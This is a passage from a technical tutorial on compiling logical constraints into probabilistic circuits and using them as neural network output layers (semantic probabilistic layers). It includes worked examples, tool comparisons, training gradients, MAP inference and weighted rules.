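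Ahmed and colleagues compile this same rule by hand in the appendix to the first version of their paper, and their branches overlap in this way. They join "cat, with dog free" to "dog, with cat free" and combine the result with "animal". Read literally, their formulas also attach "neither cat nor dog" only to "no animal", so they leave out an animal that is neither a cat nor a dog. They also count the assignment where cat, dog and animal are all true twice, so the total is still 5, the correct number. Z would be 0.524. A later version of the paper repeats both formulas. The mistake probably affects only the illustration, because the text describes the rule correctly and the experiments used circuits made by compilers.

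The fix is to make each case exclude the ones before it, as in "cat", "dog but no cat" and "neither". Their probabilities are 0.8, 0.06 and 0.14, which sum to 1. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026) uses the same method in an example, writing "c or d" as "c, or else d without c".

### Diagrams, orders and trees

Compilers produce a few standard kinds of circuit. The oldest in common use is the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), which Randal Bryant described in 1986. It is a flow chart of yes/no questions about the labels, asked in a fixed order, that ends in "allowed" or "forbidden". Each question becomes a sum with one branch for "yes" and one for "no", so the circuit is deterministic.

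The order of the questions can greatly change the size of the diagram. For the running rule, asking about the animal first takes three questions, and asking about it between cat and dog takes four. Suppose two cameras watch the same 20 objects, each gives every object a yes/no label, and the rule is that the cameras must agree. If the diagram goes object by object, with both cameras' labels side by side, it needs 60 questions. If it goes through all of the first camera's labels before the second's, it needs 3,145,725, because it must have a separate branch for every combination of the first 20 answers. Some software, such as the OBDD library CUDD, can reorder the questions while it builds the diagram, which usually makes the diagram smaller but takes longer.

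Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which Adnan Darwiche introduced in 2011, arrange the labels in a tree, called a vtree, instead of a line. Each fork divides the labels below it into two groups, and the products in the circuit must divide them the same way. For the running rule, one good tree puts "animal" on the left and "cat" and "dog" on the right. The SDD lists conditions on the left group that never overlap and together cover every case, and pairs each with what the right group must satisfy. Here it pairs "animal" with "anything" and "no animal" with "no cat and no dog", which gives the circuit we compiled by hand.

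An OBDD is the special case of an SDD in which each fork splits off a single label. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) uses SDDs because they can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs.

A good tree keeps labels that share a clause close together, such as the two cameras' labels for one object. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) builds its trees from a tree decomposition, a standard way to map how a formula's variables and constraints connect. For a small rule, a balanced tree over a sensible order of the labels is usually good enough to start with.

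SDDs are also canonical: for a given tree, two formulas with the same meaning produce the same SDD. A builder can therefore check whether two wordings of a rule are equivalent by compiling both and comparing the results. However, requiring the canonical form can make an SDD exponentially larger, according to *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026).

The third common form is d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form). It keeps determinism and decomposability but drops the shared tree, so different products can divide the labels differently. This can make the circuit smaller, but also harder to multiply by another circuit. A semantic loss doesn't need that multiplication, because the label probabilities go straight into the circuit's inputs. A layer that learns correlations between labels usually does need it, so the shared tree is often worth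 having there.

### Tools and what they accept

The Python package PySDD is a convenient starting point. The builder chooses a tree, writes the formula with ordinary "and" and "or" operators, and gets an SDD that can compute plain and weighted counts. Ahmed and colleagues used PySDD for everything except their largest path problem. For that they used Graphillion, a library for sets of paths and other subgraphs, and kept only routes shorter than 29 steps.

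*d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) compares three forms, using d4 for d-DNNF, CUDD for OBDDs and PySDD for SDDs. It uses a recent d4 algorithm that accepts formulas outside CNF. For formulas too large for one computer, *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) introduces dkc, which splits the compilation across several machines.

| Tool | What the builder supplies | What it produces |
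|---|---|---|
| PySDD | a formula over yes/no labels, and a tree | SDD |
| CUDD | a formula over yes/no labels, and an order | OBDD |
| d4 | a CNF formula, or other formulas with the newer algorithm | d-DNNF |
| C2D, Dsharp, SharpSAT-TD | a CNF formula | d-DNNF in which every sum is a question about one label |
| dkc | a large formula and several machines | the same restricted form of d-DNNF |
| cirkit | a saved SDD | a circuit that runs in PyTorch |

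Builders who write rules in a constraint-modelling language can use CPMpy, which has an interface to PySDD. The interface can only check and list solutions over yes/no variables, not search for the best one. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) introduces a data structure designed for the irregular connections of compiled circuits, which lets them run quickly on a graphics processor.

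### Compiling an ontology

Some organisations have already written their rules as an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations with statements about how they fit together. Lazzari and colleagues use a small music ontology in which artists and record labels are different things, only artists influence artists, and only artists sign to record labels. Under these rules, a network that reads biographies should never conclude that the record label Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths.

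These statements apply to every individual, so writing a copy for each pair in a database of 1,000 names would need a million variables for "influences" alone. Lazzari and colleagues avoid this by adapting a method by Rudolph and others that describes a single pair of unnamed individuals. The description, called a domino, lists what is true of the first individual, which relations link it to the second, and what is true of the second.

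1. Rewrite the ontology so that "not" applies only to single concepts, and give each nested expression a name of its own. For "punk artists are influenced by neither pop nor classical artists", the program creates a new concept X that excludes pop and classical, and requires all influences on punk artists to be X.
2. List the parts, which are the concepts and the restrictions on relations. The music ontology has six, including "artist" and "influences only artists".
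3. Create a yes/no variable for each part of each individual and one for each relation. This makes 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 variables.
4. Write the clauses. For example, if the first individual influences only artists, and it influences the second, then the second is an artist.
5. Compile the clauses into an SDD.
6. Remove dominoes that depend on a partner that cannot exist. If every artist had to have a record label, a domino with an artist could stay only if some remaining domino linked that kind of artist to a record label. Each removal can invalidate other dominoes, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes.

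For the Dischord Records example, the circuit returns 0. We can check the music rules by hand if we drop the restriction variables and keep six: artist and record label for each individual, plus "influences" and "signed to". Each individual is an artist, a record label or neither, which gives nine combinations. "Influences" is optional when both are artists, and "signed to" is optional when the first is an artist and the second a record label. Those two combinations allow two assignments each and the other seven allow one, so 2 + 2 + 7 = 11 of the 64 assignments are allowed.

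The circuit's size depends on the ontology and not on the number of artists. The circuit covers class hierarchies, exclusions, and limits on what a relation can connect. The version of description logic it is compiled from cannot express numerical constraints such as "an artist has at most one record label". Large ontologies are also a problem, since the number of clauses grew exponentially in the reported tests and some ontologies failed to compile within ten minutes.

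Because the circuit encodes the whole ontology rather than the answer to one question, it can also generate random examples that obey the rules. Lazzari and colleagues use this to make synthetic datasets. The examples are also a good way to show a rule to a domain expert, who may find it easier to spot an absurd example than a wrong clause.

### Checking the circuit before using it

A compiler guarantees that the circuit matches the formula, but not that the formula matches what the builder meant. Hand-written circuits and conversions between tools can also introduce errors. A few quick tests catch most problems.

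If the count of allowed outputs is zero, the rules contradict each other. Z is then zero for every input, so the layer divides by zero and the semantic loss is infinite.

A formula can be satisfiable and still rule out one of its labels. For example, the rules "penguins are birds", "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" allow three of the eight possible assignments, and "penguin" is false in all three. Setting each label to true in turn and counting the satisfying assignments finds such labels, because their count is zero. cirkit demonstrates this kind of query, which fixes one variable and sums over the others.

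You can check a rule by counting the assignments it allows, since the correct number is known for many rules. A ranking of four items uses 16 yes/no labels and must allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of the 65,536 possible assignments. If a rule is too large to count by hand, you can usually count a smaller version of it.

Comparing the circuit with the original formula one assignment at a time catches errors that the count test misses. The formulas in the Ahmed appendix pass the count test with a total of 5, even though one assignment gets the value 2 and another gets 0 where both should be 1. With 20 labels there are about a million assignments, which a computer can check quickly. Larger circuits need random samples, and any value other than 0 or 1 reveals a fault. The comparison is especially useful for checking determinism, because the property report in cirkit's tutorial covers only smoothness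 and decomposability.

Running the training labels through the circuit tests the rule against the data. If a correct label set returns 0, the rule has an exception the builder did not know about, and a layer built on it could never give the right answer for that example.

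## Attaching the circuit to a network and training it

The compiled circuit tests whether a set of labels obeys the rule. To turn it into the last layer of a network, Ahmed and colleagues multiply it by the network's own probabilities and rescale the result. This is their semantic probabilistic layer (SPL):

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and y is one complete assignment of labels. The network predicts the distribution q without regard to the rule, and c is the constraint circuit. Z(x) is the sum of q(y | x) × c(x, y) over all assignments y, which is the total probability that q gives to allowed outputs. The circuit takes x as well as y because a rule can refer to the input.

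The proof that forbidden outputs get probability zero takes two lines.

1. If y breaks the rule, then c(x, y) = 0, so q(y | x) × c(x, y) = 0 whatever the network predicts.
2. Sigmoids and softmaxes never return exactly 0 and the rule allows at least one assignment, so Z(x) > 0 and p(y | x) = 0 / Z(x) = 0.

The proof doesn't depend on training, so a network with random weights also obeys the rule. Rounding can turn a tiny probability into 0, which is one reason to do these calculations in logarithms.

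For the photograph with cat at 0.8, dog at 0.3 and animal at 0.4, Z is 0.484. The layer divides the probability of each of the five allowed label combinations by Z to get its output.

| Allowed assignment | q | p |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, animal | 0.224 | 0.463 |
| Cat, dog, animal | 0.096 | 0.198 |
| None of the three | 0.084 | 0.174 |
| Animal only | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Dog, animal | 0.024 | 0.050 |

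The allowed assignments keep their relative probabilities, so "cat, animal" is still four times as likely as "animal only". The probabilities of the individual labels change, and summing the rows that contain each label gives 0.661 for cat, 0.248 for dog and 0.826 for animal. The network gave cat a fairly high probability and animal a lower one, but the rule forbids a cat without an animal, so the layer lowers the probability of cat a little and raises that of animal a lot.

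### Two circuits multiplied together

In the first of two designs, q is also a circuit, whose parameters depend on the input. A small network called the gating function computes these parameters from the embedding, using sigmoids for the label probabilities at the input units and softmaxes for the weights on the sums. If q treats the labels as independent, the gating function can be the ordinary last layer, so a builder can keep an existing classifier and add the constraint circuit after it.

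An independent q still limits which distributions the layer can represent, even after the multiplication. Suppose a photograph shows one animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. The right output is 0.5 on "cat, animal" and 0.5 on "dog, animal". The rule doesn't constrain whether cat and dog appear together, so once the animal label is on, the layer leaves them independent. With both at 0.5, it puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations, including "both" and "neither".

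A mixture of independent models solves this. The network predicts several models and a weight for each, and q is their weighted average. Here one model assigns probability 1 to "cat, animal", another assigns probability 1 to "dog, animal", and each has weight 0.5. For L labels and M models, the gating function produces M × (L + 1) numbers, which is 804 for 200 labels and four models.

A mixture of independent models is also easy to multiply by the constraint circuit. The program runs the circuit once per model to get that model's Z, then averages these values using the mixture weights. This works for every rule because an independent model is a product over single labels, which the program can split however the constraint circuit requires.

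For a more elaborate q, the program has to build the product of the two circuits. It works down from the last units:

1. Two sums multiply into one sum over every pair of branches, with one branch from each circuit and the two weights multiplied.
2. Two products multiply into one product of their matching factors.
3. Two input units for the same label multiply directly.

Step 2 requires q and c to be compatible, meaning that they split their shared labels in the same way. If q separates cat from "dog and animal" while c separates animal from "cat and dog", their factors don't match. The simplest way to avoid this is to build q on the tree that the compiler used for the rule.

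Since the program can store and reuse each result, it creates at most one new unit for each pair of units from q and c. The new circuit is smooth and decomposable, so one pass through it gives Z. Ahmed and colleagues use this to prove that the layer can compute p(y | x) in time proportional to the size of q times the size of c. If q has 1,000 units and c has 10,000, their product could have 10 million. They add that products are smaller in practice. The theorem bounds the running time only in terms of the compiled circuit, which can be very large.

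### One circuit with its own weights

In the second design, which has no separate q, the gating function predicts the weights for the sums in the constraint circuit, replacing the 1s. Each sum gets its own softmax, so its weights add up to 1.

The circuit for the running rule becomes:

α × animal × (β × cat + (1 − β) × not cat) × (γ × dog + (1 − γ) × not dog) + (1 − α) × not animal × not cat × not dog

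Forbidden assignments still score 0, since changing the weights does not create new branches. The layer also needs no division by Z, because the probabilities in each bracket sum to 1, and so do the products of such brackets and their weighted average at the top. With α = 0.826, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, this circuit gives exactly the five probabilities in the table above.

The drawback is that compilation determines how many parameters the layer has. This circuit has three free parameters, but an arbitrary distribution over five assignments needs four, because the probabilities sum to one. Like an independent q, the circuit cannot represent any dependence between cat and dog when an animal is present, and more training data doesn't remove this limit.

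The limit depends on the circuit as well as the rule. If we compile the rule by asking about the cat first, then the dog, then the animal, we get:

cat × (dog + not dog) × animal + not cat × [dog × animal + not dog × (animal + not animal)]

This circuit has four sums with two branches each, so it has four free parameters and can represent every distribution over the five assignments. Two circuits that give the same semantic loss can therefore differ in which distributions they can represent when used as layers. The builder also has to make the circuit smooth before adding weights, because a compiler may leave out "cat or not cat" as always true, and then no sum can hold the probability of a cat.

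### Adding parameters to the single circuit

Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways to make a single circuit more expressive. One is replication, which makes *m* copies of the whole circuit, each with its own weights, and adds a final sum that averages their outputs. In the running example, two copies have seven parameters and can represent any distribution over the five assignments. For the animal that is either a cat or a dog, one copy represents the cat and the other the dog.

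Mixture multiplication adds the copies inside the circuit. It replaces each sum with *k* sums over the same labels, each with different weights. Where a product joined a left sum to a right sum, there are now k × k products, one for each pairing, and the sum above them weights each pairing separately. With k = 2, the example has two versions of the cat sum and two of the dog sum, so there are four pairings. This adds parameters wherever the rule's structure has a sum, while replication only mixes complete outputs.

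Neither method affects the guarantee, since every copy gives forbidden assignments a probability of 0. But several copies now cover the same allowed assignment, so the circuit is no longer deterministic, which makes it harder to find the most probable output.

Ahmed and colleagues tested different amounts of copying on 12 datasets with label hierarchies. On 10 of them, the best and worst settings differed by less than 1.5 percentage points in the share of examples with every label right. On the microscopic algae classification dataset, which had the largest gap, the smallest number of copies gave the best result. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that all 12 datasets benefit. The comparison also starts at two copies and k = 2, so it does not show how much the first step up from a plain circuit helps.

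The single circuit suits rules that compile to a small circuit, because it skips the multiplication and the division by Z. It becomes awkward for large circuits because the gating layer grows too. Predicting a million sum weights from an embedding of 512 numbers takes 512 million weights in one linear gating layer, before any copying. In the two-circuit design, the size of q doesn't depend on the size of the rule, and the builder can add models to the mixture as needed. Ahmed and colleagues used single circuits for the hierarchies, the rankings and the small path problem, and two circuits for routes across a large map, where the compiled rule was largest. For the map, they tried mixtures of 2, 4 and 8 models and used no extra gating network.

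### One training step

Each training example consists of an input x and its correct labels y\*. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, so the loss is −ln p(y\* | x). If y\* obeys the rule, then c = 1 and the loss is:

−ln p(y\* | x) = −ln q(y\* | x) + ln Z(x)

Suppose the photograph really shows a cat and no dog. One step of training an SPL with an independent q goes as follows.

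1. The network computes its scores, and the sigmoids turn them into 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4.
2. The circuit computes Z = 0.484.
3. The loss is −ln(0.224 / 0.484) = 0.770.
4. Automatic differentiation runs back through the circuit and gives the gradient for each score.
5. The optimiser passes this gradient back through the rest of the network and updates the weights.

The gradient in step 4 has a simple form. For an ordinary sigmoid layer, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the correct value. For the SPL, it is the probability after applying the rule minus the correct value. For the semantic loss, −ln Z, it is the probability before applying the rule minus the probability after. The table shows the negative of each gradient, which is the direction in which the loss moves the scores.

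| Label | Correct value | Before the rule | After the rule | Ordinary loss | SPL loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.661 | +0.200 | +0.339 | −0.139 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.3 | 0.248 | −0.300 | −0.248 | −0.052 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.4 | 0.826 | +0.600 | +0.174 | +0.426 |

The semantic loss again lowers the cat score, while the SPL raises it more than the ordinary loss does. If a step changed the scores by the amounts in the SPL column, the probability of the correct assignment would rise from 0.463 to 0.557.

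In every row, the ordinary loss is the sum of the other two, because the formula above gives −ln q(y\*) = −ln p(y\*) − ln Z. Ordinary training on a correctly labelled example therefore already includes the semantic loss, which helps explain why the extra penalty made almost no difference to digit recognition once every image had a label.

The SPL loss is the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss. It does not train the network to obey the rule by itself, because the circuit enforces the rule, so the network's raw probabilities can violate it badly. Suppose that for the blurry shape, which is equally likely to be a cat or a cushion, the network predicts 0.99 for cat, 0.01 for animal and almost 0 for dog. About 98% of its probability is then on forbidden assignments, yet after applying the rule the layer gives about 0.5 to "cat, animal" and 0.5 to "none of the three". A builder therefore cannot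 remove the layer after training to save time.

Unlike the semantic loss, the SPL loss cannot use unlabeled photographs, because it needs a y\*. It can use partial labels. For example, if a photograph has only the label "cat", the circuit can sum over the other two labels, and the loss is −ln 0.661.

A training example that breaks the rule is a more serious problem, because p(y\* | x) is then 0 and the loss is infinite. With a semantic loss, the same example only adds some conflict between the penalty and the labels. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of incorrect rules. They had language models translate written descriptions of 18 tasks into formulas, compiled these with PySDD, and trained SPLs with the cirkit library. In one task, a formula allowed only 2% of the valid outputs, and the F1 score, which balances missed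 labels against false ones, fell by 0.11 from 0.81. In the map task, F1 fell by only 0.01 and 0.03 with two formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as they should.

We would expect this pattern because training can teach a network to avoid outputs that a loose rule wrongly allows, but it cannot bring back an output with probability zero. The size of the first drop is weaker evidence, since formulas exactly equivalent to the expert's version also scored up to 0.09 lower in some tasks. Random variation between runs or different numbers of circuit parameters could explain those lower scores.

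### What independent labels cannot learn

Most neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with logic, predict each label independently and have no mixture. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) argue that this independence harms learning as well as expressiveness. Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If the network gives red the probability *r* and green the probability *g*, the semantic loss is −ln(1 − r × g), which reaches zero only if r = 0 or g = 0. Training on the rule alone therefore pushes the network to become certain that one of the lights is off, without any evidence about which.

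They prove more generally that an independent model puts all its probability on allowed assignments only if the labels it is certain about are enough, on their own, to satisfy the rule. For cat, dog and animal, the model must be certain either that there is an animal or that there is neither a cat nor a dog, and the blurry shape fits neither case.

When the outputs are independent, the set of perfect solutions can also be disconnected. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of two labels is on. The only perfect independent models then assign the labels probabilities (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network that has settled on the wrong one has to raise its loss to reach the other, and on the straight line between them the loss peaks at −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The loss is convex over full joint distributions, so the perfect solutions there are connected, but it may still be non-convex in the network's weights.

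One objection is that we can apply the rule afterwards. If r and g are both 0.5, removing "red and green" and rescaling gives one third to each of the three remaining cases, which is a sensible way to express ignorance. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that training with a semantic loss keeps reducing r × g until it reaches zero. This reply applies to semantic loss but not to an SPL, whose loss is computed after applying the rule and has no term that pushes Z towards 1.

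Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the false certainty to the training data instead. They represented each light by a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 and labeled each pair only by whether it obeyed the rule. Networks with independent predictions learned to read the digits almost perfectly from 3,200 training pairs, including some that broke the rule. When they left out the rule-breaking pairs, as van Krieken and colleagues had done, the networks predicted "both off" for every input.

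Across 20 runs, a joint model with one softmax over all four combinations did worse than the independent one, because one of the three allowed combinations took most of the probability whatever the pictures showed. Once one allowed combination has slightly more probability than the others, each training step widens the gap. Dropping independence without changing the loss can therefore make results worse.

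Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the traffic-light task is unusually easy. A pair that breaks the rule must be two 1s, so those pairs show the network what a 1 looks like. They used a different task, in which the network is told only whether two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer right. Such a misreading of the inputs that still gives correct answers is called a reasoning shortcut. All 20 of their independent models solved the task, but 11 had learned the swapped reading.

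The data don't distinguish the two readings, (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the best a model can do is give each a probability of 0.5. A model that treats the digits as independent can't do this, because giving each digit's two values a probability of 0.5 gives all four pairs 0.25, and the output no longer indicates whether the digits differ. A joint model can represent the even split, and it learned to do so with a loss that favours spreading probability evenly over the valid pairs. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 7%, against 55% for the independent model.

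The same joint model read only 76% of the digits correctly in the traffic-light task, where the independent model read 99.9%. A model that predicts the digits one after the other did better overall, but it did best on the traffic lights only with the semantic loss, and it was well calibrated on the other task only with the spreading loss. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that the architecture and the loss both matter, along with expressiveness.

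Faronius and Dos Martires point out that some neurosymbolic programming languages can express any distribution by adding extra independent random choices to a program. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but note that the programs in standard benchmarks are fixed and don't include such additions. Consistent with both views, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that independence is a modelling choice, and that the negative results hold whenever a model's builder assumes it.

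For an SPL, the dispute about shortcuts matters mainly when the training data lack some of the labels that the rule mentions. With complete labels, each digit is identified directly, and the remaining question is how many models the mixture needs. The circuit greatly reduces that number. In the earlier example of ranking four items, there are 16 labels and 24 valid orders. Without a circuit, a mixture that gives invalid rankings no probability needs 24 independent models to cover all the valid orders, one for each, because changing any single label of a valid ranking makes it invalid. With the circuit, one independent model is enough to give every valid order some probability.

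That one model still cannot represent every distribution over the 24 orders, which takes 23 free parameters. It has 16 scores but only nine free parameters, because adding the same amount to all four scores for one item, or for one position, changes nothing after rescaling. By this count, representing every distribution takes at least three models, though real preferences may be regular enough for fewer.

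## Reading out predictions and checking what is guaranteed

A trained layer gives every allowed assignment a probability, but most applications need a single answer. Whether that answer obeys the rule depends on how the program picks it.

### Sampling and the most probable assignment

To draw a random sample, the program starts at the circuit's last unit and moves down. At each sum it picks one branch at random, at each product it follows every factor, and at each input unit it sets a label. In the single-circuit layer with α = 0.826, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, it takes the animal branch 82.6% of the time, then switches cat on with probability 0.8 and dog on with probability 0.3. In a two-circuit layer the branches don't sum to 1, so the program first computes the total under each unit in an upward pass, then picks branches in proportion to those totals. Samples can show someone several plausible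 answers, but two runs on the same photograph can differ.

Most applications need the MAP state, the single most probable assignment. In a deterministic circuit, the program finds it by replacing sums with maxima, as in the hand-compiled example, and then following the branches that gave each maximum back down the circuit. Ahmed and colleagues prove that this takes time proportional to the size of q times the size of c if both circuits are deterministic and compatible.

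An independent q meets that condition, but a mixture of independent models doesn't, and neither does a single circuit with extra copies of its sums.

### Using maxima when the circuit is not deterministic

*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) explains that replacing sums with maxima in such a circuit gives only an approximation, because each maximum keeps only the largest share of an assignment's probability.

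*Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Conaty, Mauá and de Campos, 2017) gives a small example of the problem, a mixture of three models over two labels. We can read the labels as cat and dog, for a photograph that all three models are certain shows an animal. Each cell below is the model's weight times the probability it gives to the assignment.

| Assignment | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Total |
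|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 0.056 | 0.240 | 0.054 | 0.350 |
| Cat, animal | 0.024 | 0.160 | 0.216 | 0.400 |
| Dog, animal | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.150 |
| Cat, dog, animal | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.100 |

The approximation finds the largest single cell, 0.240, and returns "animal only". The most probable assignment is "cat, animal", but its probability is spread over all three models, and its largest cell is 0.216.

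The answer is still allowed. The program follows only branches with a score above zero, so the assignment it returns has a share above zero. An assignment's total score is at least as large as any of its shares, so the program never returns a forbidden assignment, whose total is zero.

In a mixture of M models, the returned assignment is also at least 1/M as probable as the best one, because the largest cell in the best row holds at least 1/M of that row's total. With four models, it is at least a quarter as probable. Conaty and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee much better in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In deeper circuits, the worst-case gap can grow exponentially with the size of the circuit.

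Scoring each model's most probable assignment under the whole mixture improves the result with little extra computation. Here those assignments score 0.150, 0.350 and 0.400, so the program finds the right one. Conaty and colleagues tested a modified algorithm that never does worse than the plain approximation and often did much better, though the gains were smaller on circuits learned from real data. Ahmed and colleagues used the plain version for their non-deterministic circuits.

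### The thresholding trap

Existing software often takes one probability per label and compares each with 0.5. A circuit layer can supply these probabilities, but thresholding them can produce an output that the layer would never return.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three labels is on, and the layer gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Thresholding at 0.5 turns all three labels off, which violates the rule. The MAP state has only the first label on.

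Thresholding minimises the expected number of wrong labels, so it chooses the empty output, which the rule forbids. The empty output always has one wrong label, while choosing the first label gives two wrong labels 60% of the time, or 1.2 on average. Tuning a system on per-label accuracy can therefore favour forbidden outputs.

Implications such as "a cat is an animal" do not have this problem. Every allowed assignment with a cat also has an animal, so the layer's probability for animal is at least as high as its probability for cat, and applying the same threshold to both always respects the rule. For the photograph, the probabilities are 0.826 for animal and 0.661 for cat.

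At a threshold of 0.5, the same is true of any clause with two parts, apart from exact ties. The output can break "A or B" only if "not A" and "not B" both have probabilities above 0.5. The layer never makes both true together, so their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Clauses with three or more parts, such as "at least one of these three", can still be broken. Exclusions can also fail at lower thresholds. If red has 0.45 and green has 0.40, a threshold of 0.3 switches on both lights.

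### What the guarantee covers

The circuit layer sets p(y | x) = 0 for every input x and every assignment y that breaks the rule. Samples, exact MAP states and the approximate MAP states above therefore all obey the rule, whatever the training data and however unusual the input. A penalty does not guarantee this. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, note that even a semantic loss of exactly zero in training may not carry over to new inputs.

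The guarantee holds only if every input has at least one allowed output. For example, if a route may use only the edges that remain on a damaged map, and no route remains, Z is zero and the layer cannot produce an answer.

It also leaves three things open.

An output that obeys the rule can still be wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues note that a constraint specifies which outputs are possible, and that only data can show which one is correct. A layer with random weights always obeys the rule, but its predictions are useless. Enforcing the rule can even add errors. If the photograph shows a cushion, the separate sigmoids' prediction of "cat, not dog, not animal" has one wrong label, while the layer's prediction of "cat, animal" has two.

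Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, study networks trained with ordinary independent labels, where the program applies the rule only when it reads out the MAP state. They prove that this never turns a completely correct answer into a wrong one, as long as the correct labels obey the rule. If the correct assignment was already the most probable, it still is after the program removes the forbidden ones.

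Software can partly check whether the builder encoded the rule correctly. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) describes tools that produce a proof that the compiled circuit is equivalent to the original formula, which a formally verified program then checks. The tools work regardless of which compiler made the circuit, but they can't detect a formula that differs from what the builder meant.

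The Warcraft experiment, in which a network finds the lowest-weight route across a game map, has a restriction of this kind. Ahmed and colleagues limited the rule to routes shorter than 29 steps "as determined on the training set". The shortest route between opposite corners of the 12 × 12 map takes 22 steps, and any detour adds an even number, so the layer allows routes of 22, 24, 26 or 28 steps. If the lowest-weight route on a new map winds around a lake in 30 steps, the layer gives it probability zero and returns a shorter route without warning. Its outputs still score 100% on a test that only checks whether they are valid paths.

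The layer does not check whether the rule is true. If the rule has exceptions, the layer gets every one of them wrong. If the exceptions are common enough, some will be in the training data and cause problems during training.

### Training labels that break the rule

If an annotator tags a photograph "cat" but forgets "animal", the loss is infinite. The network can't learn from this example, because no change to the weights can make the probability of those tags positive. In many programs the infinity also produces "not a number" values, which the next update can spread to every weight.

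A less obvious failure occurs if the program computes the loss as −ln q(y\*) + ln Z without first checking y\* against the circuit. For the mislabelled photograph this gives −ln 0.336 + ln 0.484 = 0.365, which looks like an ordinary loss but is lower than the 0.770 for the correct labels "cat, animal". Training then moves probability towards the forbidden assignment, Z shrinks towards zero, and the loss falls without limit. A correct loss is never negative, so a negative value is a sign of this mistake.

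A builder can find these examples beforehand by running every training label set through the constraint circuit and counting the failures for each clause. Failures spread across many clauses suggest careless annotation. The builder can correct those labels, or keep only the certain ones and let the circuit sum over the rest. If one clause causes most of the failures, the clause itself is probably wrong or has exceptions.

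Passing this check doesn't prove that the rule is true. If 10,000 randomly chosen label sets all pass, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The Warcraft limit would pass automatically, because it came from the same training labels. Labels that weren't used to write the rule give a fairer test.

### Weighted rules for rules with exceptions

When a rule has real exceptions, the circuit can keep the assignments that break it and scale down their scores, as an alternative to a hard rule or a training penalty. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) multiplies an assignment's score by e^(−βλ) for each rule it breaks, where λ is that rule's weight and β scales all the weights. With β = 0 the weighted rules have no effect, and as β grows they approach hard constraints.

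The earlier rules "penguins are birds", "penguins do not fly" and "birds fly" together made the label "penguin" impossible. Suppose we keep the first two hard and give "birds fly" a factor of 0.1 (βλ = 2.3). For a penguin, a network outputs 0.9 for bird, 0.2 for flies and 0.8 for penguin. The table shows the five assignments that the first two rules allow.

| Assignment | Network's score | "Birds fly" hard | "Birds fly" weighted |
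|---|---|---|---|
| Not a bird, flies | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Not a bird, does not fly | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| Bird, flies | 0.036 | 0.643 | 0.281 |
| Bird, does not fly | 0.144 | 0 | 0.113 |
| Penguin (a bird that does not fly) | 0.576 | 0 | 0.450 |

The layer predicts a flying bird with 64% confidence under the hard rule, but a penguin under the weighted rule. The weighted rule's factor of 0.1 makes a flightless bird ten times less likely relative to the other options, and strong evidence from the picture can outweigh that.

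The only change needed to weight the rule is that the compiler keeps the branch for a bird that doesn't fly, with a weight of 0.1, instead of dropping it. The circuit can stay smooth, decomposable and deterministic, so Z and the MAP state can still be computed exactly. Unlike a training penalty, the weighted rule also acts on every prediction.

Song and Hoehndorf compare what happens when some of the rules are wrong. If the errors change the penalty on any assignment by at most ε, the logarithm of its prior probability changes by at most 2βε. But a single hard rule that excludes a real case makes the divergence from the correct distribution infinite and leaves no gradient to learn from. They use hard rules for what is true by definition and give weights to the rules that experts supply. A weighted rule is no longer guaranteed to hold, so weighting is a poor choice for the rule that the two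 medicines must never be combined.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Song and Hoehndorf developed weighted rules for networks whose rules use concepts that have no labels in the training data. These networks are prone to reasoning shortcuts, such as reading the digit 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, as described earlier.

Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The training data pair dashcam pictures with the correct action, stop or go, but don't label the pedestrians or the lights. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, still satisfies the rule and always chooses the correct action, so more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error.

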